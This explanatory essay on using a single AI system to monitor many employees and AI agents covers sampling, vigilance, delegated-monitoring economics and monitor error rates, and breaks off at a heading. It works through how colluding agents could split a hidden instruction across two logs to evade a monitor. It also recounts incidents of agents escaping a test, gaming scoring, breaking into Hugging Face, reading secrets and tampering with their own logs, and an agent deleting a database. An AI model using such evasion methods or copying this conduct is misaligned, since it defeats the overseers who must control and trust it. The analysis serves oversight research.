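# Giving one AI system the job of monitoring many people and machines

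## What a broad monitoring role is

An AI overseer is an AI system whose job is to monitor the conduct of others and to report or act on what it finds. For example, an insurance company might have two thousand people and several thousand AI programs handling claims, writing code and answering customers. They share the same mailboxes, files and databases, and the company logs everything they do there. One AI model reads the entire log. One night an account copies 4,000 customer files to an outside address, and the model alerts the security office. The account belongs to a claims handler, but a program using her login copied the files while she was asleep.

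The company is invented, but software for much of this is on sale. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* teaches administrators of its Purview compliance software to add AI programs to an insider-risk policy "the same way you would include a user". Once such a program sets off a trigger, for instance by moving data out of the company, Purview scores its activity against the risk indicators the administrator chose. Purview produces no risk signal for a program that no policy covers.

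The programs in the example are AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, code or payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that returns one answer to one question has no such loop, so it doesn't meet the definition. A company can start many copies from one specification, and each running copy is an agent with its own context, so the number of agents can grow far faster than the number of staff. Many agents also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts or answers.

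Monitoring means using such records to watch conduct and report what looks wrong. The role is broad when it is a standing task of watching many people and machines across many activities, as it is for the model at the insurance company. A fraud filter on card payments doesn't have a broad role, because it covers millions of people but only one activity. Neither does a detective with a warrant, who may look into everything a suspect does but is investigating only that one person.

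### Watching and stopping

Monitoring alone does not prevent failures. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that work before or during an action and can prevent a failure. Oversight covers review after the fact and policy-level decisions, and is meant to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. They count an anomaly detector as oversight because it alerts a human, who needs a separate means of intervening, such as the right to suspend an account, to prevent a failure.

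The line between oversight and control depends on where one sets the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. Management can describe the inspector as an outside check on the machines or as one part of a larger controlled process. Other writers don't draw the line. Reid and colleagues define oversight as enough visibility for the responsible humans to interpret what agents do and to intervene, so their definition includes the power to stop an agent. Distinguishing watching from intervening is useful because a suspicion that justifies a second look at a log may be far too weak to justify freezing someone's account.

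A company can also block an AI agent's actions without monitoring the agent. For example, a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, keeps an agent away from the payment system whether or not anybody reads its logs. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider the objection that companies should rely on such limits instead of monitoring. They reply that limits only help against failures that somebody predicted.

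### Four questions that fix the breadth of a role

How broad a role is depends on whom the overseer watches, what it records, what it may do, and to whom it answers.

A company that sets out to watch only its machines will also end up reading much of what its staff write. Microsoft advertises monitoring of both humans and AI agents, with policies for each, and its customer notice *Insider risk management for risky agents* describes separate sections for users and agents in the same portal. In practice, though, the two overlap. An administrator who uses Purview's ready-made template to check conversations with Microsoft's Copilot agents selects the employees whose conversations the software will read, not the agents. Agents also use people's identities, as in the insurance company. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), an agent typically logs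 in and acts for a person with that person's permissions.

The overseer can record only logins and file transfers, or also the content of messages. For AI agents, a company can also log every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent, though Srikumar and Nguyen advise against keeping all of it. No employer has a transcript of an employee's reasoning, so an overseer that reads agents' chains of thought monitors them more closely than it could monitor people. Law also limits what the overseer can record. In a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a security vendor, 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detection, more than named any other barrier, Help Net Security reports.

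An overseer may be allowed only to observe behaviour, or also to flag it, stop it or punish it. Purview's insider-risk alerts are an example of flagging. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives one of its internal monitors the power to stop actions. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that every action of the research and engineering agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform passes through that monitor before execution. Punishment works differently for people and machines. An employee can lose a job, but Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities are transient. A company can do little more to an agent than withdraw its permissions, shut it down or change the underlying model. Any penalty in the ordinary sense has to fall on a person or an organisation, which is one reason to want, as Reid and colleagues do, an identifiable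 party who answers for each agent.

The overseer may answer to a security office, a board, a regulator or an outside inspector. The developers of the most advanced AI answer largely to themselves, though this has begun to shift. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. Separately, the nonprofit METR reviewed internal Anthropic data on the pace of development. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish admits that the company redacted a lot of the resulting report and so made METR's work harder for others to check.

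### Three things that "one system" can mean

People who discuss one AI that watches everybody often conflate three arrangements. The first is a pooled record, in which someone can analyse the logs of many people and machines together. The second is a single judgement, in which one model, or copies of it, decides what counts as suspicious everywhere. The third is a single authority, in which one body decides what the overseer looks for and acts on its findings.

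Pooling information lets an analyst connect events that mean little apart, but it also gives an intruder one place to break into. Using one model to judge every case holds everyone to the same standard. If that model has a blind spot, however, every place that relies on it will make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges, or one judge in several places, make on the same cases. Reid and colleagues describe this problem among working agents, where many copies of one specification carry the same flaw, and the reasoning also applies to copies of an overseer. A single authority can act quickly and without negotiation, but it can also turn the system to purposes outside its original one, which critics of surveillance call function creep.

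Real products don't always combine a single judgement, a pooled record and a single authority. Microsoft's notice announces a "Risky Agents" policy that switches on automatically for all agents hosted on two of its platforms. Unrelated companies therefore start from the same idea of what a risky agent looks like, but each sees its own alerts, can tune the policy and decides how to respond. This is close to a single judgement, with no pooled record across companies and no single authority over them. According to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued for a separation of this kind, in which one party provides the intelligence and another holds authority over it. Microsoft sells security tools to the second party, so the argument suits its business, though it may still be right.

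| Arrangement | Pooled record | Single judgement | Single authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents (Raj) | Yes, on its most-used internal platform | Largely: the company's own monitors judge all actions there | Yes, the company |
| Purview's policy for risky agents, across customers (Microsoft) | Only inside each customer | Largely: one default policy, which customers can tune | No, each customer acts for itself |
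| "Federated" deployment, in which several organisations accept common rules (Reid and colleagues) | Possible, through shared logging | No, each organisation governs its own agents | In part: the common rules bind everyone |
| A common format for agents' records (proposal of Srikumar and Nguyen) | Not required | No | No |

The common format in the last row would specify what each record must contain, such as the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. Companies could then run comparable monitoring while keeping their logs on their own servers. A common format alone may provide some of the benefits that people expect from one big system.

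### From record to consequence

Five steps connect an act to its consequence. A person or machine collects the records, combines them, flags what looks suspicious, reviews the flags and acts. Anthropic published figures in September 2026 that illustrate most of these steps. In August, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three measures the company uses to assess its monitoring: coverage (how much the monitors check), latency (how soon they check it) and escalation rate (how much they pass on).

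The monitor first collects records, and any gap in them affects every later step. Anthropic reports that it covers all the agents on that one platform. An ordinary bank would find this harder because, as Srikumar and Nguyen observe, its agents' records are held by several companies that do not share them.

Combining means joining records across accounts, systems and time. Anthropic runs a second, offline monitor that takes in activity after the fact, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. This step also has to settle attribution, meaning which agent caused an outcome and which person or organisation was behind that agent. At the insurance company, the log has the claims handler's name on it, and only a separate record of what her agent was doing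 that night shows that she wasn't responsible.

A model flags something by scoring what it has read and raising an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. In August, Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the offline monitor's flags at one to two per 1,000 transcripts, and Raj gives the weekly total as roughly 100,000.

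Judging whether figures like these are good news requires three other numbers that a count of alarms doesn't provide. The miss rate is the share of real cases that the overseer fails to flag, the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and the base rate is how common real cases are among everything it watches. One block in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave well and the monitor catches most real cases, or that the agents behave worse and the monitor misses many of them.

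Review filters the flagged material further. Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts go through more automated review, and about 50 a week, or one flag in 2,000, reach a human. Microsoft likewise offers AI "triage agents" that summarise alerts and help security teams decide which matter most. By the time a person looks at a case, machines have selected it and may have written the summary. This can lead to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict over their own evidence.

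Acting is usually the last step, but an online monitor that blocks within seconds acts before any human can review the case, so any review comes afterwards. Most companies are much slower. The security chiefs in the Trellix survey put the time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours and the time to respond at another eight. Whether fifteen hours is too long depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood cite bank fraud, where the bank can sometimes reverse a transfer that it catches late. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* recounts how an agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May 2026 and deleted the production database along with its backups. A report the next morning would not have restored the data, though a check before the deletion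 might have saved it.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

There are more agents now, and they can do more. Between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

Over the following months, AI agents took a series of unauthorised actions, some of them run by AI developers themselves. In March an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. In June an agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government Medicare portal. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By October Microsoft had named the risk "agentic insiders" and widened a security programme to deal with it (Lagonsin, 2026,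 *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*).

It is less clear how common such incidents are. In the Trellix survey, 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to at least one insider incident in the past year. But Trellix sells protection against such incidents, and the figure counts any link, however trivial. Among companies that reported incidents, AI and autonomous systems accounted for 28% of them on average, deliberate abuse by staff and other trusted users for 29%, and carelessness by those same people for 43%. Since people still cause most incidents, an employer who buys an overseer to monitor AI agents has a reason to use it on staff as well.

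## Coverage and cost of reading every record

The first argument for an AI overseer is that people can't read everything that now needs reading. Anthropic's 30,000 agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Mint, or roughly 370 every second. If a person took ten seconds to check each one, the company would need about 17,000 full-time staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of the company's agents among three things Anthropic thinks the public should be able to track.

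Anthropic is an extreme case, but the volume of code is also growing well outside the company. Developers saved about a billion changes to GitHub, the main site for storing software, in all of 2025. By mid-2026, they and their agents were saving 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company as its engineers used AI to produce more code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI, and ten months later they roughly had. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but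 the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

It isn't clear that this harmed the company. Developers didn't reverse accepted changes more often than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Counting reversals would also be of little use for detecting deliberate sabotage, because developers wouldn't reverse a sabotaged change until someone noticed it.

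Evidence from a larger set of pull requests is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 accepted requests per quarter. Humans reviewed about 80% of requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for requests with such signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Human review fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work shows the most automation. But it was only about 50% for that group in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole shortfall.

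### What a sample misses

An organisation that can't read every record can read a random sample, which works well for measuring how common a fault is. If a reviewer reads 10,000 records chosen at random from a million and finds the fault in 200 of them, about 2% of the million have it.

Random sampling is a poor way to find one particular record. If only one record is harmful, a company that reviews 1% of its records at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If there are *k* harmful records, and the reviewers recognise every one they read, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 10% for ten records, 50% for 69 and 95% for 299. Sampling will therefore probably catch a thief who copies files every day for a year, but will almost certainly miss an agent that deletes a database once.

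Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of one part of its internal traffic, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That part included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. At that rate, Anthropic would have a 50% chance of catching at least one harmful record only if there were about 350 of them.

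Reviewers can catch more harmful records by concentrating on the riskiest activity. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavy monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loans and much less for one that summarises meetings. They point to network security, where engineers learned to log, for example, one packet of data in 1,000 and to watch the riskiest parts of a network more closely. Suppose a tenth of a company's records contains half of the harmful ones, and the company can read 1% of its records. If it picks them all from that tenth, its chance of finding a single harmful record rises from 1% to only 5%. Someone also has to know in advance which tenth to read, so the method is weakest against failures that nobody predicted, which are the ones Srikumar and Nguyen most want monitoring to catch.

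### Why people miss rare events

Human readers may miss even the records that reach them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep a reliable watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer on a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

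Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up on each picture sooner when they rarely found anything.

Some of these misses may come from hasty key presses. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But the effect also shows up among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists the same set of mammograms twice, once mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and once in a test where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary screening and 12% in the test.

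Harmful actions by AI agents are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. Anthropic's monitor blocks about one action in 47,000. A person who read those actions for eight hours a day, at ten seconds each, would see a blocked action about once every 16 working days. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that better agents make the job harder, because people who supervise an agent that is nearly always right become complacent and are less likely to notice when it goes wrong. The paper also points out that an agent loses much of its practical value if its user has to review every action.

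An AI reader doesn't miss things out of boredom, because a company can start it afresh on every record and the thousandth gets the same attention as the first. It can still miss things for other reasons.

### Sharing one reader among many watchers

All of this favours using AI to read records, but each organisation could run its own AI reader. The standard economic argument for sharing one among many organisations comes from Douglas Diamond's *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984), a theory of why banks exist.

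Diamond starts with a business that borrows from many savers. Only the business can see how its project turned out, so it can falsely claim to have failed and keep the money. Each saver can pay to check, but then they all pay for the same check. A bank can check once on behalf of everyone, but it might cheat the savers or not bother to check.

Suppose *m* watchers each want the results of checking *n* parties, and each check costs *K*. If the watchers work separately, they spend *nmK* in total. If they appoint one delegate, they spend *nK* on the checks plus *D*, the cost of keeping the delegate honest. Delegating costs less when *nK* + *D* < *nmK*, or *D* < *nK*(*m* − 1).

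For example, a bank might run 1,000 agents that five bodies want to monitor: its security office, its auditor, its regulator, its insurer and the supplier of the AI model. If checking one agent costs 10, separate monitoring costs 50,000 in total, while a delegate costs 10,000 plus *D*, so sharing saves money if *D* is below 40,000. With only one watcher, there are no duplicate checks to cut, so a delegate never saves money. The saving also shrinks as checks get cheaper, so cheap AI reading weakens the case for a shared reader even though it strengthens the case for reading every record. If AI cuts the cost of a check from 10 to 0.1, sharing saves money only if *D* is below 400.

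Diamond's main result is that *D* can be small. In his model, the bank promises savers a fixed return and suffers a penalty if it falls short, so they never need to inspect its books. This arrangement is expensive with only one loan, because even an honest bank would often suffer the penalty through bad luck. With many independent loans, good and bad luck average out, so a bank that has done its job can almost always pay. The cost of delegation per loan therefore falls towards zero as the number of loans grows.

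An overseer could make a similar promise about how many incidents it will miss. Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents has a 1% chance per year of causing an incident that the overseer misses even when it watches honestly. If the incidents are independent, the expected number is ten a year, with a standard deviation of about three. Forty missed incidents in a year would be strong evidence that the overseer had neglected its work.

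The inference fails when incidents tend to happen together. If each agent has probability *p* of an incident, and the correlation between any two agents' incidents is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the yearly total is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). With *ρ* = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, so an honest delegate could easily have a year with forty incidents. The watchers can then no longer judge the delegate by its results and have to inspect how it works, which increases *D*.

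Independence is a poor assumption when many of the agents are copies of one specification, and correlated errors in the overseer make the problem worse. Diamond's model also assumes that one check satisfies everybody. A regulator looking for discrimination in lending and an insurer looking for theft check the same log for different things, so the delegate may have to read it twice. In that case, the five bodies might do better to share the log and each run their own reader. They would pay to collect the records only once and would not have to accept a single judgement.

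### What the reading costs

Someone has to store the records before anyone can read them. Srikumar and Nguyen think full logs would be too expensive to be practical for a bank with many agents, but they don't estimate the cost.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for forbidden content as it appears, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic has since cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

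Commercial monitors use the same design. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a three-stage monitor for coding agents. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic, for instance by approving any action that only reads a file. A cheap model checks the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. If the stronger model costs 20 times as much per action, this setup costs about 8% as much as sending every action to the stronger model.

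The newest method is cheaper still. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes having Claude judge each conversation right after it responds. The processed conversation is still in memory, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. Claude flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separate classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower the score. The method also relies on a model to report on its own conduct, which is a bigger assumption when the concern is the model's behavior rather than the user's.

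### What AI readers miss

Cheaper monitoring can be less accurate. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI check approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's engineers report that before actions run, the check catches roughly 83% of "overeager" ones, which go beyond what the user asked for. The blog mbgsec (2026) reproduces the underlying test results. A fast first filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of the real overeager ones. Adding a second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for a coding tool but may not be for a security system.

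The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, of which the monitor missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Real cases are rare, so developers write their own. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic test their after-the-fact monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts containing the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do. A developer can make thousands of these, but they only measure how well the monitor catches attacks the developer thought of.

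A monitor may also miss things in long records. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested language models by giving them a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. GPT-3.5 did worse with the answer in the middle of the stack than with no documents at all. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of the effect is out of date, but an agent's transcript can be far longer than the stacks in that experiment. A monitor that passes tests on short transcripts therefore still needs testing on long ones.

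A monitor can perform worse when it sees more of the record. Diario TI reports that METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in which the monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it saw only the actions, and about 1% when it also saw the chain of thought. The rate probably fell because the chain of thought justified the actions and the monitor accepted the justification. This is one incident, and in other cases an agent's reasoning may reveal its misconduct.

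### Records that never reach the reader

A company may miss some records even when it believes it reads them all. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic the monitor should have received from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also delay monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. In March, a METR researcher testing part of Anthropic's monitoring found that changing one setting made the system much less likely to monitor an agent's traffic.

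*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a second-hand account on a personal website, describes a larger gap, in which an Anthropic classifier for biological risks never ran on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the company's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Someone had turned off blocking with a switch that also turned off the logging of warnings. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the conversations, which was possible only because the company had kept them. People then checked 62 that the model had marked as high-risk and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. The episode shows that AI monitoring can leave large gaps, but it also supports using AI for this work, because a human team could not have reviewed 133 million conversations.

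Other records are out of reach because they belong to someone else, such as the model's supplier or the cloud provider, who has commercial and legal reasons not to hand its logs to a common overseer. One way around this is to run the monitoring system where the records are stored. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a trial of a system that looks for misuse in transcripts that business customers keep in their own storage, under their own encryption keys. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team reads whatever the system flags, while Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but can't see the conversations. This removes one obstacle for companies that won't let a supplier keep copies of their data. The system covers their use of Anthropic's models, so a bank that buys from three suppliers would still need another way to read the three sets of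 records together.

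## Seeing patterns that no single record shows

An organisation can read every record and still miss a plan if each record looks innocent on its own. This is the main argument for pooling records. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of AI agents may do harm that nobody could predict from the properties of each agent. The paper also warns that centralised oversight of very large groups may not be possible, because so many agents contribute to each outcome.

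Pooling records can help when they mean something only in combination, or when each holds a little evidence and the total is convincing.

### A plan split between two records

Suppose a plotter wants to hide a nightly instruction in the logs of two agents at the insurance company. The instruction is a bit *M*, where 1 means "pay the false claim tonight" and 0 means "wait". The plotter flips a fair coin to get another bit, *K*. The first agent's log contains *K*. The second agent's log contains *K* if *M* is 0 and the opposite of *K* if *M* is 1.

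| Instruction *M* | Coin *K* | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (wait) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (pay) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (pay) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the instruction *M* is, each log is equally likely to show 0 or 1, so no one can learn anything about *M* from one log alone, however skilled they are. A reader with both logs can determine *M* by comparing them, because they differ exactly when *M* is 1.

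An overseer wouldn't know the code, so it would have to notice the pattern. If the plotter wants a false claim paid every night, the two logs differ every night. The logs of two unrelated agents have a 1 in 128 chance of differing seven nights in a row. A week of data would therefore be strong evidence for an analyst who already suspected these two agents.

An overseer that suspects nobody in particular needs more data. Among 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic runs, there are roughly 450 million pairs, and about 3.5 million of them would differ every night for seven nights by chance. The overseer would need 36 nights before the expected number of these coincidences fell below 0.01. If the plotter splits the instruction among three agents, any two of their logs also look unrelated. The overseer then needs 49 nights, which isn't much longer, but it has to check 4.5 trillion combinations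 of three agents.

Pooling the logs also fails if part of the secret is never recorded. The two agents could agree in advance on another string of random bits and use it to scramble the second log. The logs would then look unrelated even side by side. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that agents can make hidden messages impossible to detect from the text alone.

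### Adding up weak signals

Suppose an overseer gives every agent a suspicion score and raises an alarm when a score passes 3. Honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an honest agent triggers an alarm about 0.13% of the time.

Suppose 400 agents join a scheme that shifts each agent's score by 0.2 standard deviations. Each agent then has about a 0.26% chance of passing the threshold. On average, one of the 400 will pass it, compared with 0.5 if all were honest, so individual alarms are almost useless for detecting the scheme.

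The overseer can instead add up the 400 scores and divide by 20, the square root of 400. If the scores are independent, this pooled score, or *z*, also has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 for honest agents and 400 × 0.2 / 20 = 4 for the agents in the scheme. The pooled score for the agents in the scheme passes the threshold of 3 about 84% of the time, and the false alarm rate is still 0.13%.

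This result depends heavily on independence. A software update or a busy Monday can raise everyone's score at once. If *n* agents each have a shift of *δ*, and the correlation between any two agents' scores is *ρ*, the pooled *z* is on average

*z* = *δ*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of only 0.01, the pooled *z* falls from 4 to about 1.8, and the overseer detects the scheme about 11% of the time. If it doesn't know about the correlation and keeps using the old formula, it raises a false alarm about 9% of the time instead of 0.13%. Watching more agents doesn't solve this, because *z* never rises above *δ*/√*ρ*, which is 2 in this example.

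As with incidents, scores are likely to be correlated when many of the agents are copies of one model. An overseer can remove some of the shared noise by comparing the suspected agents with similar agents outside the group, but only if it knows which agents to suspect. Otherwise, it may also dilute the signal by including agents that aren't involved. If only 40 of the 400 agents are in the scheme, pooling all 400 scores gives a *z* of 0.4, even if the scores are independent.

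Much of the practical difficulty is finding the records that belong together. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers targeted about thirty victims by splitting their operation into requests that each looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to do this automatically. It groups similar sessions from different accounts, and when a group has accumulated enough weak signs of misuse, a language model reads the suspicious sessions together.

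Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding attacks of their own design in simulated traffic. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns at a false alarm rate of 1.47%. A monitor that read one session at a time caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. The gain was modest, and it shrank as innocent traffic grew very large. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers reused variants of the same trick across accounts.

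### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the argument for pooling records, because investigators later published what the agents did and who had seen signs of it.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was training some of them and running others through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in the test isolated from the internet and from one another. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal service, and agents had discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. The table below is based on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

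| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows | None |
| Around 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | None that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | A security tool, then on-call staff, who trace the scan to ExploitGym and find the message board | Staff advise that the test can continue |
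| 5 July | The package service fails after days of heavy use by agents | A monitoring system, then incident responders, who find that agents had gained administrator control | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it |

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used this board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to trick the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

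Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged activity that was an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

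### What pooling could have changed

Pooling the agents' logs would have shown the scale of the problem. A single log might show one agent leaving or answering a note, but only the combined logs show hundreds of agents dividing up work. They also show that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined it. The combined logs point to a cause as well, since OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

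Pooling records across companies would probably have helped too. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing these details, but a week after the attack ended. A shared record might have revealed the connection during the attack.

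But people at OpenAI had already seen much of the important evidence. The team that noticed the activity in late May knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access. The staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were using the board and moving through the network, and they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

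OpenAI's leaders lacked information that others in the company had. On 5 July, those responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it twice. A shared file of incident reports might have fixed this without any AI system reading all the logs. The on-call staff might have decided differently on 27 June if they had seen the May report and a count of the agents involved, but there is no way to know.

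OpenAI says in hindsight that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation. Even if the claim is right, it is better evidence for reading every record than for pooling them. The agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about the board and about cheating, so a monitor that read one agent at a time could have caught them. OpenAI had mostly used such monitoring on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like these. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when they must pause a run.

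The investigation also shows how hard a pooled record is to read once it is assembled. METR's team of three had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team took some time to notice. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team. METR also found that some of the agents under review had tampered with parts of their own logs, so an overseer can't assume that a complete pooled record is accurate.

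### A pooled record of the stock market

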